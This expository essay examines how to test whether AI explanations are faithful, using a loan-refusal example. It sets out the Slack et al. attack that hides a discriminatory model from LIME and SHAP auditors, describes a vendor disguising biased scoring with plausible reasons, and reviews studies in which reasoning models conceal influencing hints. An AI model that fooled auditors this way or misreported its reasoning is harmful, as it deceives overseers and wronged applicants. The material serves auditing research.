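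The bottleneck should also keep out any information that has no concept of its own, such as the applicant's neighbourhood. In practice, extra information can leak through the concept values, a known weakness that *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) found concepts that matched nothing meaningful in the input. The name of a unit in the network, such as "debt burden", shows what the designers intended, but a checker still has to find out what the unit responds to.

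### The presence check, step by step

A check for a built-in mechanism can follow four steps, each of which needs a different kind of access.

1. **Read the design documents.** The checker needs the maker's specifications and training records, but not the model itself. These should state which kind of mechanism the system has, what goes into it, and whether the decision stage receives any other input. For a self-explaining network, they should also give the weight of the penalty.
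2. **Find the component in the code.** This takes the source code, plus some evidence, such as a matching hash, that the bank runs the same version. In a bottleneck model, the checker follows every connection into the final stage. A connection that carries the raw application around the concepts is a side channel, whatever the documents say.
3. **Trigger it.** Black-box access is enough. The checker submits a range of applications and sees whether reasons appear each time and differ between applicants who differ. This would expose the printer with three fixed reasons.
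4. **Alter or remove it, and see whether the decision changes.** The checker needs a copy of the system to modify and run, which normally means white-box access. Some makers might instead offer an interface for editing the concepts.

The fourth step requires the most work from the maker and is the most informative. If a checker changes the debt figure inside the bottleneck from 50 to 30 percent, the score should rise by 80 points. If the checker changes the same figure in the output of a post hoc module, the score will stay at 337, because the module only describes a decision that the network has already made. That result refutes a claim that the reasons are part of the decision, though it does not show that the module is fraudulent.

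A change in the decision is harder to interpret. The self-explaining network that attributed everything to job stability would pass the fourth step, because its score is the sum of the numbers it prints, and changing any non-zero number changes the score. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) applies a similar test to several bottleneck designs, replacing concept values with correct and incorrect ones. It treats a strong response as consistent with less information bypassing the concepts, but not as a direct measurement, since a bottleneck with more capacity might also respond more strongly.

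Sweijs and Romansky are therefore right that a system can be checked for the first three steps, given documents, code and a working copy. The fourth step tests a causal connection as well as the existence of a part, and a maker worried about its trade secrets has more reason to refuse it.

### IEEE 7001: presence as a scale

IEEE 7001-2021, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, is the fullest attempt to make the presence of a self-explaining mechanism testable. IEEE (2021), the engineers' association, lists it as active. The standard defines levels of transparency and what a maker must show to reach each one, but it does not tell designers how to make a system transparent. It covers software as well as robots, and IEEE's description of its scope includes a credit-scoring system whose incorrect recommendation leads to a rejected loan application.

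Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, explain the draft version, which distinguishes five groups of people with different needs and gives each group its own scale, from 0 for no transparency to 5 for the most achievable. Each level is a yes-or-no test, in which the required property is "demonstrably present or it is not". The examples in the middle column of the table below come from the draft's abbreviated tables for robots and its fictional case studies, and the last column applies them to the bank.

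| Group | Examples of levels | What the bank might show |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1: a manual; 2: an interactive version; 3: an answer to "why did you just do that?"; 4: an answer to "what would you do if…?" | A button beside the score that displays the three reasons |
| General public and bystanders | 1: the system identifies itself as a machine; 2: the public can find out what data it stores | A letter stating that software scored the application |
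| Safety certifiers | 2: descriptions of the system and of how the maker validated it; 3: a simulation of it | Test results on past loans |
| Accident investigators | 2: a time-stamped log of inputs, commands and outputs; 4: the same log with reasons for high-level decisions | A full trace of the refusal, including the reasons |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 1: certified quality management; 2: an ethical risk assessment; 4: complete audit trails | The bank's own assessment of the harm from wrong refusals |

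The draft's worked examples are a fictional robot teddy bear and a fictional hospital vacuum cleaner. The bear reaches levels 1 and 2 for users, level 1 for the public, and level 2 for the other three groups. The vacuum cleaner's specification includes no "why" function because the machine has only a few behaviours and shows them with lights and sounds. The exemption is sensible, and a checker can dispute it because the maker has to write down the reason.

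The scheme fits a loan system less well than it fits a vacuum cleaner. The loan officer is a user, but the applicant never operates the software. If the applicant counts as a member of the public, the examples for that group cover knowing that a machine is at work and what data it stores, but not getting reasons. The bank could score well by explaining the system to its own staff while giving no reasons to an applicant it refused.

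A system can also comply by reaching only level 1 for a single group, so a manual for the loan officers would be enough. Winfield and colleagues warn that it would therefore be misleading to state only that a system complies. A proper statement gives the level for each group, along with the evidence. IEEE also runs a certification programme, CertifAIEd, which covers transparency among other subjects, according to the IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*. A buyer shown a certificate should still ask which levels the system reached and for whom.

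The yes-or-no method becomes harder to apply towards the top of the scale. The draft left level 5 for users undefined. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) describes it as continuous explanation that adapts to the user's information needs and context. An inspector can see whether a "why" button exists, but would have to judge whether an explanation has adapted enough, and two inspectors might well disagree.

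More seriously, the draft's user test for level 3 doesn't check whether explanations are honest. The draft defines transparency as the transfer of honest information relevant to the causes of a decision, but the test requires only that the function exist and provide an explanation. This probably seemed a minor gap in 2021, because Winfield and colleagues considered levels 3 and 4 beyond the state of the art in robotics. A maker can now connect a language model that answers both kinds of question fluently, whether or not its answers reflect what produced the decision. Winikoff and colleagues include veracity in their own scoresheet. The assessor must rate the reliability of the explanations, if only crudely as low or high, and record what the maker does to ensure it. Winikoff and colleagues place more trust in reasons that come directly from the decision-making module, or from a log of what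 it did, than in reasons from a separate model.

### Should the law require readable models?

If a regulator required the bank to use a scorecard or a short rule list, most of this checking would be unnecessary. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for such a rule in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019). She argues that a separate explanation can't be completely faithful to a black box, because it would then be equivalent to the model and nobody would need the black box. An explanation that matches the model for 90 percent of applicants is wrong about the other 10 percent, and applicants can't tell which group they are in. Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions nobody should use a black box where a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require anyone who introduces a black box to report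 how accurate the readable alternatives are.

The usual reply is that readable models make more mistakes. Gyevnar and colleagues write that such models are usually somewhat less accurate. Sweijs and Romansky quote a 2020 review that found a clear trade-off between performance and interpretability, and they expect military competition to push states towards less transparent systems. A wrong decision harms people even when they can read the reason for it. If the bank decides 10,000 applications a year and its readable model has an error rate one percentage point higher, 100 more people a year get the wrong decision.

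Rudin disputes that this loss is typical, at least for data in which each column already means something, like the entries on a loan form. One piece of evidence is a 2018 contest in which the credit-scoring company FICO asked teams to build a black box that predicted whether people would repay home-equity credit, and then explain it. Rudin and Joanna Radin report in *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* (2019) that Rudin's team instead entered a readable model that was about as accurate as the black boxes.

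The results for images are mixed. In the knee x-ray test by Koh and colleagues, the best bottleneck models had a typical error of 0.418 on the arthritis scale, against 0.441 for a standard network, so the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. In their second test, identifying 200 species of birds from photographs, the best bottleneck model was wrong 19.9 percent of the time and the standard network 17.5 percent. These models are also only partly readable, because a person can follow the step from bone spurs to arthritis but not the step from pixels to bone spurs. Probably neither result would satisfy Rudin's strict rule.

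More recent work gives some support to both sides. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* still describes post hoc explanations as often lacking robustness and fidelity, which supports Rudin's objection to them. But *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* treats leakage as still a problem in 2026, so a network with readable parts is not a safe substitute for a readable model.

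A general ban on unreadable models therefore seems hard to defend, since no readable model may work nearly as well for photographs or free text. The case for a ban is much stronger for loan forms, though Rudin's weaker rule looks the most practical. The bank would fit a good scorecard to the same past loans as its network, test both models on loans not used to fit either, and publish the difference. A regulator could repeat the comparison. But a bank that wants to keep its network has little reason to put much effort into the scorecard, so the regulator might have to build a rival scorecard itself.

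The regulator would also have to define "readable". A scorecard with 400 terms has the same form as one with three, but nobody could keep all 400 in mind. Even three weights may mean little to an applicant until someone explains them in a sentence, as Gyevnar and colleagues point out about simple linear formulas.

### A mechanism that passes and explains nothing

The most accurate model in the bird test was a multi-task model, which was wrong 16.2 percent of the time, less often than the bottleneck models or the standard network. It estimates the same named concepts, such as wing colour, but on a separate branch from the one that identifies the species. Koh and colleagues note that editing the concepts in such a model does not affect its prediction. Its description of a bird might therefore be correct without being the basis on which it named the species. A maker who chooses a design for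 accuracy alone could end up with this one.

Suppose a vendor sells the bank a network that scores people mainly by their neighbourhood and shopping habits. The vendor trains a second branch of the network to imitate the reasons that loan officers gave in old refusal letters. The design documents describe an explanation component, the code contains it, and every refusal triggers it. The reasons differ sensibly between applicants. For example, people with large debts read about their debts. The component meets Gyevnar and colleagues' definition of explainability, which requires a system's output to come with an automatically generated output that has "the syntactic form of an explanation".

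The fourth step of the check would show that removing the branch leaves the decision unchanged. But the same is true of a legitimate post hoc module, so the vendor could call the branch post hoc and pass the check.

The vendor could even arrange for the decision to change, by feeding the three concepts into the score alongside the hidden inputs but giving them very little weight. For the refused applicant, neighbourhood and shopping habits might now account for −243 points, debts for −12, employment for −5 and inquiries for −3, which again makes 337. If a checker sets the debt concept to zero, the score rises to 349. For an applicant on 395 points, the same rise of 12 would turn a refusal into a loan. An inspector who asks only whether altering the reasons can change a decision would therefore find that it can.

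The letter would list debts, employment and inquiries, in the correct order of size. Together they account for 20 of the 263 points the applicant lost. Without those deductions the score would be 357, and the bank would still refuse the loan.

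## Whether an explanation is true of the system

The vendor's letter misleads the applicant even though each of its three reasons played a small part in the refusal. To catch this, a checker has to test whether the reasons are faithful, meaning that they accurately describe what the network does. An explanation can be good in several other ways without being faithful.

### Plausible, stable and complete

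Plausibility is how convincing people find an explanation. The vendor trained its second branch for plausibility alone. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, such as when a judge relies on it to assess a prediction of reoffending. They also advise against asking people to rate faithfulness, because anyone who knew how the model worked would not need the explanation.

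Measuring whether people make better decisions with the explanations also doesn't show whether the explanations are true of the system. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights random meaningful words when a model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model, even though every explanation would be false.

A stable method gives similar explanations for similar cases. A printer that puts the same three reasons on every refusal is perfectly stable, whatever the actual reasons were. A faithful method may sometimes have to be unstable. If a network has learned a sharp cut-off at debts of 45 percent of income, applicants at 44 and 46 percent should get different reasons.

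A complete explanation covers everything that affected the decision. The vendor's letter is far from complete, because it leaves out the 243 points the applicant lost for neighbourhood and shopping habits. Some researchers use "completeness" as a synonym for faithfulness.

Jacovi and Goldberg, like Rudin, expect no post hoc method to be strictly faithful, so critics can nearly always find a counterexample. They propose instead measuring how faithful a method is for particular tasks or groups of similar inputs. For the bank, this would mean measuring how often the printed reasons are wrong, and for which applicants.

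### Removing the reasons

In the most common test, the checker removes the features that an explanation names and records how far the score moves. Every field on a loan form needs a value, so the checker has to replace each removed value with another. The table shows the result for the refused applicant, who scored 337 on the original scorecard.

| Factor replaced | Score with a typical successful applicant's value | Score with zero |
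|---|---|---|
| Debts | 417 (up 80) | 537 (up 200) |
| Employment | 397 (up 60) | 325 (down 12) |
| Inquiries | 382 (up 45) | 412 (up 75) |

The test gives the same order as the letter (debts, employment, inquiries) when it uses typical values. If it uses zeros instead, employment is no longer a reason for the refusal, because even one year in the job earned the applicant 12 points. Both columns are calculated correctly from the same scorecard.

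The same thing happens with images. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested more than 15 methods that mark the pixels most important to a network's decision. They replaced the marked pixels in over 2,000 photographs and measured how quickly the network's score fell. The ranking of the methods depended heavily on what replaced the pixels, such as a fixed colour, random noise or a local average. They also proved that the best method changes with the replacement even for simple linear formulas such as the scorecard.

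Removal can also create inputs unlike any in the model's training data. Suppose the applicant is 20 years old and the checker replaces one year in the job with six. The network would then score someone who started work at 14. If the bank's past loans include nobody like that, the new score may be poor evidence of how the network treats employment.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. They replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in a large set of photographs, and the accuracy of a standard network fell from 76.68 percent to 0.5 percent. A new network trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53 percent, so most of the drop came from the pictures being unlike the first network's training data rather than from the loss of information. Picard and colleagues tested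 existing replacements and found none that both removed the information and kept the pictures similar to the training data. They designed a new one that does better on both counts.

A checker can also reverse the test by keeping the named reasons and making everything else favourable. The two versions can disagree. Suppose a network refuses anyone who has high debts or a short time in the job, and an applicant has both. Lowering only the debts does not change the refusal, so the removal test suggests that debts did not matter. The refusal also stands if the checker keeps the debts high and makes everything else favourable, which suggests that debts alone were a sufficient reason.

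*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that three common tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. It rewrites eight published tests in one mathematical form and argues that they differ because "faithful" leaves open what an explanation means. On a refusal letter, "excessive obligations" could mean "without your debts you would have got the loan" or "your debts alone were enough to refuse you". In the example above, only the second is true. The paper's argument seems right, so a checker has to decide what a printed reason means before choosing a test for it.

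Tests of explanations can also be easy to pass. One score in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) is the share of inputs for which changing the top-ranked feature moves the prediction more than changing the bottom-ranked one. An explanation could get a perfect score even if it put all the features in between in the wrong order. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that popular tests often give different answers about which method is best, and recommends using several and reporting where their results conflict.

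### Retraining without them

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called remove-and-retrain, which avoids giving a network inputs unlike its training data. They removed the pixels that an explanation method ranked highest from every training and test image, trained new networks on the altered images, and measured the fall in accuracy. If the method had found the important pixels, accuracy should fall sharply. Many popular methods did no better than choosing pixels at random.

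They first tried the test on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried any information. When they removed features in the worst possible order, with the useless ones first, the original model's accuracy soon fell, which made this bad ranking look good. When they retrained the model, accuracy held until they had removed 75 percent of the features and started removing the informative ones.

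The retrained model, however, is not the one that refused the applicant. If the bank removes recent inquiries and retrains, the new network may get the same information from the number of recently opened accounts. Accuracy then barely changes, even though the original network may have relied heavily on inquiries. The blanks can also carry information, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out about the positions of missing pixels. If the bank blanks out inquiries only where they were the top reason, the new network can learn that a blank means many inquiries.

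For images, retraining has another bias. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred the maps of important pixels before running the test. Blurring a map without using the network cannot add information about the network, yet one kind of blurring improved the result in 74 of 81 comparisons and another in 76. Removing pixels in clumps seems to improve the score. On a set of bird photographs, a retrained network was 71 percent accurate after half the pixels were removed at random, but only 28 percent accurate after half were removed as a single random rectangle. Neither removal depended on what the network used. Loan forms have no neighbouring pixels to blur, so the bank should worry more about duplicated information.

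### Scrambling the weights

If an explanation depends on what a network has learned, it should change when someone destroys that learning. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this idea to build two tests for saliency maps, which highlight the pixels a method identifies as important. In the first test, the researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. In the second, they shuffled the labels on the training images, trained a network to memorise them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

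Two of the methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced almost the same maps when the weights were random. Their maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects without using any information about a network. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the test. With some other methods, a bird's outline stayed visible after several layers had become random, so an inspector judging by eye could easily have missed that the map no longer matched the original in which pixels counted for or against the answer.

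Later work has made the results for particular methods less certain. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), Guided Backpropagation passed when each picture contained several objects and only one determined the label, so whether a method passes depends partly on the task. Researchers still use the check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to an image model designed to be interpretable and found that the maps changed when its weights were randomized.

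The check is useful for rejecting methods, but passing it proves little. A program that listed the true reasons in reverse order would pass. The vendor's imitation branch might also pass if the checker scrambled the whole network, because that would garble the imitated reasons too. The checker should scramble only the part that computes the score. If the reasons stay the same, they don't depend on that part.

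### Planting a known cause

In all these tests, nobody knows the correct explanation. *XAI-Units* (2025) notes that most measures therefore show only how a method compares with other methods. The alternative is to build a model whose reasons for its outputs are known. The XAI-Units benchmark does this, and is modelled on unit tests in software engineering, which are small checks with known results.

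To test the bank's explanation program, a checker could build a model that refuses people solely because of their postcode, run the program on it and see whether the letters mention postcodes. If they don't, the program is unfit for use. A program that passes can find one crude cause in a simple model, but it may still miss a subtle cause in the bank's real network, or one that someone has deliberately hidden.

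### Hiding a cause from LIME and SHAP

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) planted causes and then concealed them. LIME scores slightly altered copies of an application. SHAP divides the difference between an applicant's score and a reference score among the features. To do this, it repeatedly replaces different combinations of the applicant's values with reference values. Both methods therefore run the model on many invented applications, which often look unlike real ones.

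The attack exploits this difference in three steps.

1. The attacker builds a model that discriminates, for example by looking only at race or gender.
2. The attacker trains a detector to tell real records from the altered copies that an explanation method makes.
3. The attacker combines the two. When the detector finds a real record, the discriminating model decides. When it finds an altered copy, a harmless model answers instead.

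Slack and colleagues tested this attack on records of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida, 1,994 US communities and 1,000 German loan applicants, keeping a tenth of each dataset for testing. For the German loans, the real decision depended only on gender, and the harmless model used loan payments as a share of income. The attack changed the main reason in LIME's explanation from gender to loan payments for 91 percent of the test applicants. In the other two datasets, where the true cause was race, it succeeded for every test case. For one defendant, LIME gave race a weight of −0.42 and everything else zero before the attack. Afterward, it gave race zero and a meaningless extra feature 0.42.

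SHAP was harder to fool than LIME. The attack kept the true cause from appearing as the main reason for 85 percent of the German applicants, 84 percent of the defendants and all of the communities. With two decoy features instead of one, success fell to about 70 percent in the two datasets where the researchers tried this. The attack on SHAP also changed some of the model's decisions about real people, because the detector sometimes misclassified them as altered copies. The disguised model agreed with the original discriminating model on only 80 percent of the German test cases, while the version built against LIME agreed on all of them.

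Newer methods do better against this particular attack. *SHLIME* (2025) repeated the experiment on the Florida defendants and found that some combinations of LIME and SHAP detected the hidden bias much better. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) tested a new explanation method on all three datasets and presents it as invulnerable to the attack. But the disguised models in that test were built to fool LIME and SHAP. An attacker who knew that the bank used the new method would build a detector for that method's invented inputs, so resistance to the old disguises is only modest evidence that the method is invulnerable.

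*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a review, describes a 2025 attack that manipulates the set of similar cases LIME uses to produce its explanation, so that auditors and the people affected see different explanations. A checker who can read the code has a fair chance of finding a detector like the one Slack and colleagues built, but this is harder with only black-box access.

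### When the reasons are built in

Explanations that come directly from a model's calculation seem much more likely to be accurate, and Gyevnar and colleagues call them "truthful to the decision process by design". Jacovi and Goldberg argue that built-in interpretability is only a claim until someone has tested it. Their example is attention, a mechanism in language models that gives each word a weight. Many researchers treated these weights as explanations until later studies cast doubt on whether they reflected the model's reasoning.

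In a concept bottleneck, extra information can leak through the concept values and make a printed reason false. Suppose the bank's bottleneck network passes its concept values to the weights in the earlier concept table: −400 for debt burden, +120 for job stability and −150 for recent credit-seeking. An applicant with debts at 40 percent of income, three years in the job and five inquiries should score 600 − 160 + 36 − 75 = 401, just enough for a loan. But the network has learned to output a debt burden of 0.46 instead of 0.40 for people from a certain neighbourhood. An applicant from there with the same record scores 377 and is refused, and the letter gives their debts as the reason, although they would have got the loan if they had lived elsewhere.

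If the neighbourhood helps to predict repayment, and the concepts are the only route to the score, training can unintentionally lead the concept values to encode it. The model would still pass the test of altering a concept, because the score does depend on the reported debt burden, and the average error in that figure might look acceptable. To find the leak, a checker has to compare the debts the model reports with the applicants' real debts, neighbourhood by neighbourhood. This is possible because "debt burden" has a correct value. It would be much harder to say what the network should have reported for a concept such as "financial discipline".

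Prototype networks have a different weakness, which is that people are likely to misread the comparisons they show. Suppose one shows the loan officer the refused application next to the past default that it matched. The officer sees similar debts and jobs, but the network measures similarity in its own internal numbers, and the match might come mainly from both people having applied at three in the morning. A checker can test this by changing only the time on the application and seeing whether the match weakens. The same problem can arise with photographs, where a person sees a similar wing but the match might come from lighting or blur.

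### When explanation methods disagree

Even without an attacker, two reasonable methods can give different reasons for the same decision. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 said they had often run into such conflicts. In a separate online study of 24 data scientists, 86 percent of responses came from participants who either settled the conflict arbitrarily, such as by choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to settle it.

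One interviewee had seen a loan refusal for which one explanation method counted a bankruptcy against the applicant and another counted it in the applicant's favour. The interviewee concluded that the model could be trusted on the first explanation but not on the second. This reaction is natural, but it relies on how plausible each explanation sounds. The second explanation might have been the faithful one if the network had learned something absurd about bankruptcies.

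Agreement between explanation methods isn't good evidence that an explanation is true of the system, because a provider can train the model to produce that agreement. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train a model so that explanation methods agree about it more often, with a setting that controls how much. The stated purpose is to help practitioners, but a bank could use the same setting to make its explanations look reliable.

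### The argument of Bordt and colleagues

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) build roughly the following general argument on this disagreement.

1. The law wants explanations so that people can trust a decision, contest it or do better next time. Only true explanations serve these purposes.
2. When a bank refuses a loan, the bank and the applicant have opposing interests. The bank has no incentive to give an explanation that would help the applicant challenge it.
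3. A complicated black-box model has no single true reason for a decision. Each explanation method measures a different property of the model, and several are defensible.
4. The bank chooses the method, its settings, the reference data and the model itself, so it can pick the explanation that suits it without breaking any rule.
5. An examiner can't prove that the bank chose wrongly, since no correct explanation exists for comparison. An examiner who is allowed to query the model would do better to ignore the explanations and test the decisions directly.
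6. Post hoc explanations therefore cannot do what the law wants of them where interests conflict.

The evidence for the fourth premise is strong. On the German loan data, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different explanations per person of the form "you would have got the loan if...". They trained a second model that was about as accurate as the first (74 against 76 percent). For a typical applicant, fewer than half of the explanations that held for the first model also held for the second. On diabetes data, two models agreed on 94 percent of predictions, but SHAP explanations could differ even where the models agreed. A bank could therefore get a convenient explanation without cheating.

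The third premise is more doubtful. Bordt and colleagues are right that nothing in a complicated network determines how much each feature "contributed". But a more definite statement, such as "with debts at 30 percent you would have scored 417", is true or false, and anyone who can run the model can check it. Shanklin and colleagues similarly conclude that judgements of faithfulness can be definite once someone has specified the claim. The premise is therefore a stronger objection to vague explanations than to post hoc explanations in general.

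The fifth premise works for an examiner looking for discrimination, who can submit matched applications and doesn't need the letters. It works less well for the applicant, who can't query the model and wants to know what to correct before applying again. Someone has to choose which few reasons go in the letter, and if the bank shouldn't choose freely, a rule has to limit its choice.

### Could a standard fix the method in advance?

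A standard could name the explanation method, its settings, the reference group and the number of reasons. The bank could then no longer try several explanations and choose the one it preferred, and an examiner could rerun the procedure and compare the letters.

US rules on refusal letters show how much choice a loose version leaves lenders. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the official interpretation requires no particular method of choosing reasons but gives two examples. A lender may compare the applicant with people at or slightly above the pass mark, or with all applicants. The table shows both comparisons for the refused applicant, using invented averages.

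| Comparison group | Average years, debts and inquiries | Points lost on debts | On employment | On inquiries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just above the pass mark | 2 years, 44 percent, 3 | 24 | 12 | 30 |
| All applicants | 4 years, 38 percent, 3 | 48 | 36 | 30 |

If the letter has room for two reasons, the first method gives inquiries and debts, and the second gives debts and employment. This happens even with a scorecard that anyone can read, so the freedom Bordt and colleagues describe extends beyond black boxes. An applicant who had the weights could at least redo the sum with the other group.

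Shanklin and colleagues favour comparing the applicant with a profile close to the pass mark, because the letter should explain why the bank refused the loan instead of granting it, and because applicants need to see where they fell short. They examined a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing reasons with a version of SHAP. The procedure allows such a comparison, but the researchers illustrated it with a much more favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of every feature. A standard could fairly easily specify which comparison to use.

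It would be harder to stop the bank from choosing a convenient model. A bank that trained twenty networks of nearly equal accuracy could deploy the one with the least awkward explanations, and the prescribed method would still run correctly every time. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* offers a partial remedy. It tests explanations across a group of similarly accurate models and looks for differences that don't match differences in how the models behave. A regulator would need access to the rejected networks to use it. An attacker could also learn from a published method which invented inputs to detect. Keeping the settings secret would be little protection, because the attack by Slack and colleagues worked equally well when they changed several of LIME's settings.

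A standard may also measure the wrong thing. In *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability*, Sovrano, Sapienza and colleagues (2021) note that a technical report by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC lists continuity, consistency and selectivity as key measurements of explanations. They treat truthfulness as separate from explainability because a wrong explanation can still be a good one, as often happens in science. A bank could then score well on explainability while giving false reasons, unless the standard also tested faithfulness.

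Some choices would remain disputed even in a careful standard. Shanklin and colleagues give the example of an applicant whose short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise the predicted risk by 4 units, though neither raises it alone. Missed payments independently add 3 units, and recent inquiries add 2.5. The Wells Fargo procedure splits the 4 units equally between credit history and credit use, so a letter with two reasons names missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the risk by the full 4 units, more than correcting either factor named in the letter. If the credit bureau had misreported how much credit the applicant was using, the letter would not prompt the applicant to check.

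## Language models that explain themselves

A language model seems to remove the need to choose an explanation method. Suppose the bank replaces its scoring network with a language model that reads each application and decides. A loan officer can then ask why the model refused the applicant, whether the debts counted for more than the short time in the job, and what the applicant should change, and get a fluent answer to each question. The same system makes the decision and writes the explanation, so it meets the core of Leue and colleagues' definition of a self-explainable system.

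A language model produces an explanation the same way it produces any other text, by repeatedly picking a likely next piece. If an application shows debts at 50 percent of income, a likely explanation for a refusal mentions debts, because people usually cite debts when explaining such refusals. The model would probably mention debts even if the refusal had depended on the applicant's postcode. According to *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024), earlier studies found that such self-explanations convince people, but it is unclear whether they accurately describe the model's behaviour.

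### Before the answer, after it, or about the inside

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model takes this text as input for whatever comes next, so the reasoning can affect the decision. It need not, because the application is still part of the input and the answer may in effect be settled before the first written step. Steinhardt (2026), in *Foundation Models for Oversight*, writes that a tool for overseeing AI should answer, among other questions, whether the chain of thought is "load-bearing" or rationalises an answer already chosen.

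If the officer asks the model for reasons after the refusal, the explanation it writes can't have affected the decision. The explanation is true only if the model can work out what led to the refusal. The model can reread the application and its own answer, but any other model could do the same. A sensible explanation is therefore not evidence that the model has special knowledge of how it reached its answer.

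A report about internal states, such as "the postcode raised the estimated risk early on", is a claim about the activations inside the network. A checker can't confirm such a report from the application and the letter, and needs an independent way to examine the activations. An October 2025 paper listed in the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where Anthropic publishes research on the inner workings of its Claude models, found evidence that language models can introspect on their internal states.

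### Planting a hint

The usual test of written reasoning introduces a known cause and looks for it in the text.

1. The researcher asks the model a multiple-choice question and records the answer.
2. The researcher asks again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours option C.
3. If the model now answers C, the researcher counts the hint as having influenced it.
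4. A judge, usually another language model, reads the reasoning and decides whether it acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The best-known results come from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), which added six kinds of hint to questions from MMLU and GPQA, two standard tests of knowledge. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that, in these tests, when a hint influenced the answer, the reasoning acknowledged it 25 percent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so a long, careful-looking trace is not evidence of faithfulness. Further training that rewarded good outcomes raised acknowledgement rates only modestly before the gains levelled off.

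Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with 498 questions and more explicit hints. Hints given in words changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of them. The table gives the results, in percent, for five of the models. The first two columns of figures come from judging the same reasoning in two ways, once with a single language model, Claude Sonnet 4, and once with keyword rules and a panel of three other models for unclear cases. The last two columns come from a cruder search for words related to the hint.

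| Model | Acknowledged, according to Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to rules and panel | Hint words in the reasoning | Hint words in the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9 | 97.6 | 97.8 | 5.3 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0 | 71.9 | 89.6 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8 | 94.8 | 95.5 | 72.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3 | 98.9 | 99.3 | 79.9 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7 | 37.1 | 59.5 | 29.8 |

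Faithfulness rankings depend heavily on the choice of judge. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models according to the rules and panel, but seventh according to Sonnet 4. Scores also differ between studies. DeepSeek-R1 scores 74.8 percent in Young's study but scored 39 percent in Chen and colleagues' study. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model explain the difference. A faithfulness score therefore means little without the wording of the hints and the name of the judge.

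The gap between reasoning and final answer is even larger. Averaged over the 12 models, hint words appeared in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning traces and 28.6 percent of the final answers. Young takes this to suggest that models recognise the hint internally and suppress it in the answer. A keyword count can't really show that, because a final answer is often short and leaves out nearly all of the reasoning. Either way, if the bank writes its letter from the final answer, the applicant may never learn of an influence that is plain in the reasoning.

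Reasoning was least likely to acknowledge social pressure. Sonnet 4's reasoning acknowledged the hint 35.5 percent of the time when the hint was that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation and 53.9 percent when it was an expert's opinion, compared with 79.4 percent when it came from unauthorised access to the answer key. A loan file could easily contain the first two kinds of hint, such as an earlier refusal or a note from a senior officer who expects the applicant to default.

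Some answers may change for reasons other than the hint. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the same model can give different answers to the same input, and argues that tests shouldn't treat a single run as definitive. Young reduced this problem by setting the models to always pick the most likely text, but a few of the "influenced" answers might have changed even without the hint.

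Tests with planted hints also miss any cause that nobody thought to plant. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions instead. A checker could ask the bank's model whether applicant A is a better risk than applicant B, and separately whether B is a better risk than A. If the model answers yes both times and supports each answer with a different line of reasoning, at least one of those arguments probably did not determine the answer. In the paper's tests, models that reason at length before answering did better than others but were still not entirely faithful.

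### Editing the reasoning

A checker can also change the reasoning itself. According to Young, Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes and paraphrasing it. They found that the answer's dependence on the written reasoning varied substantially between tasks.

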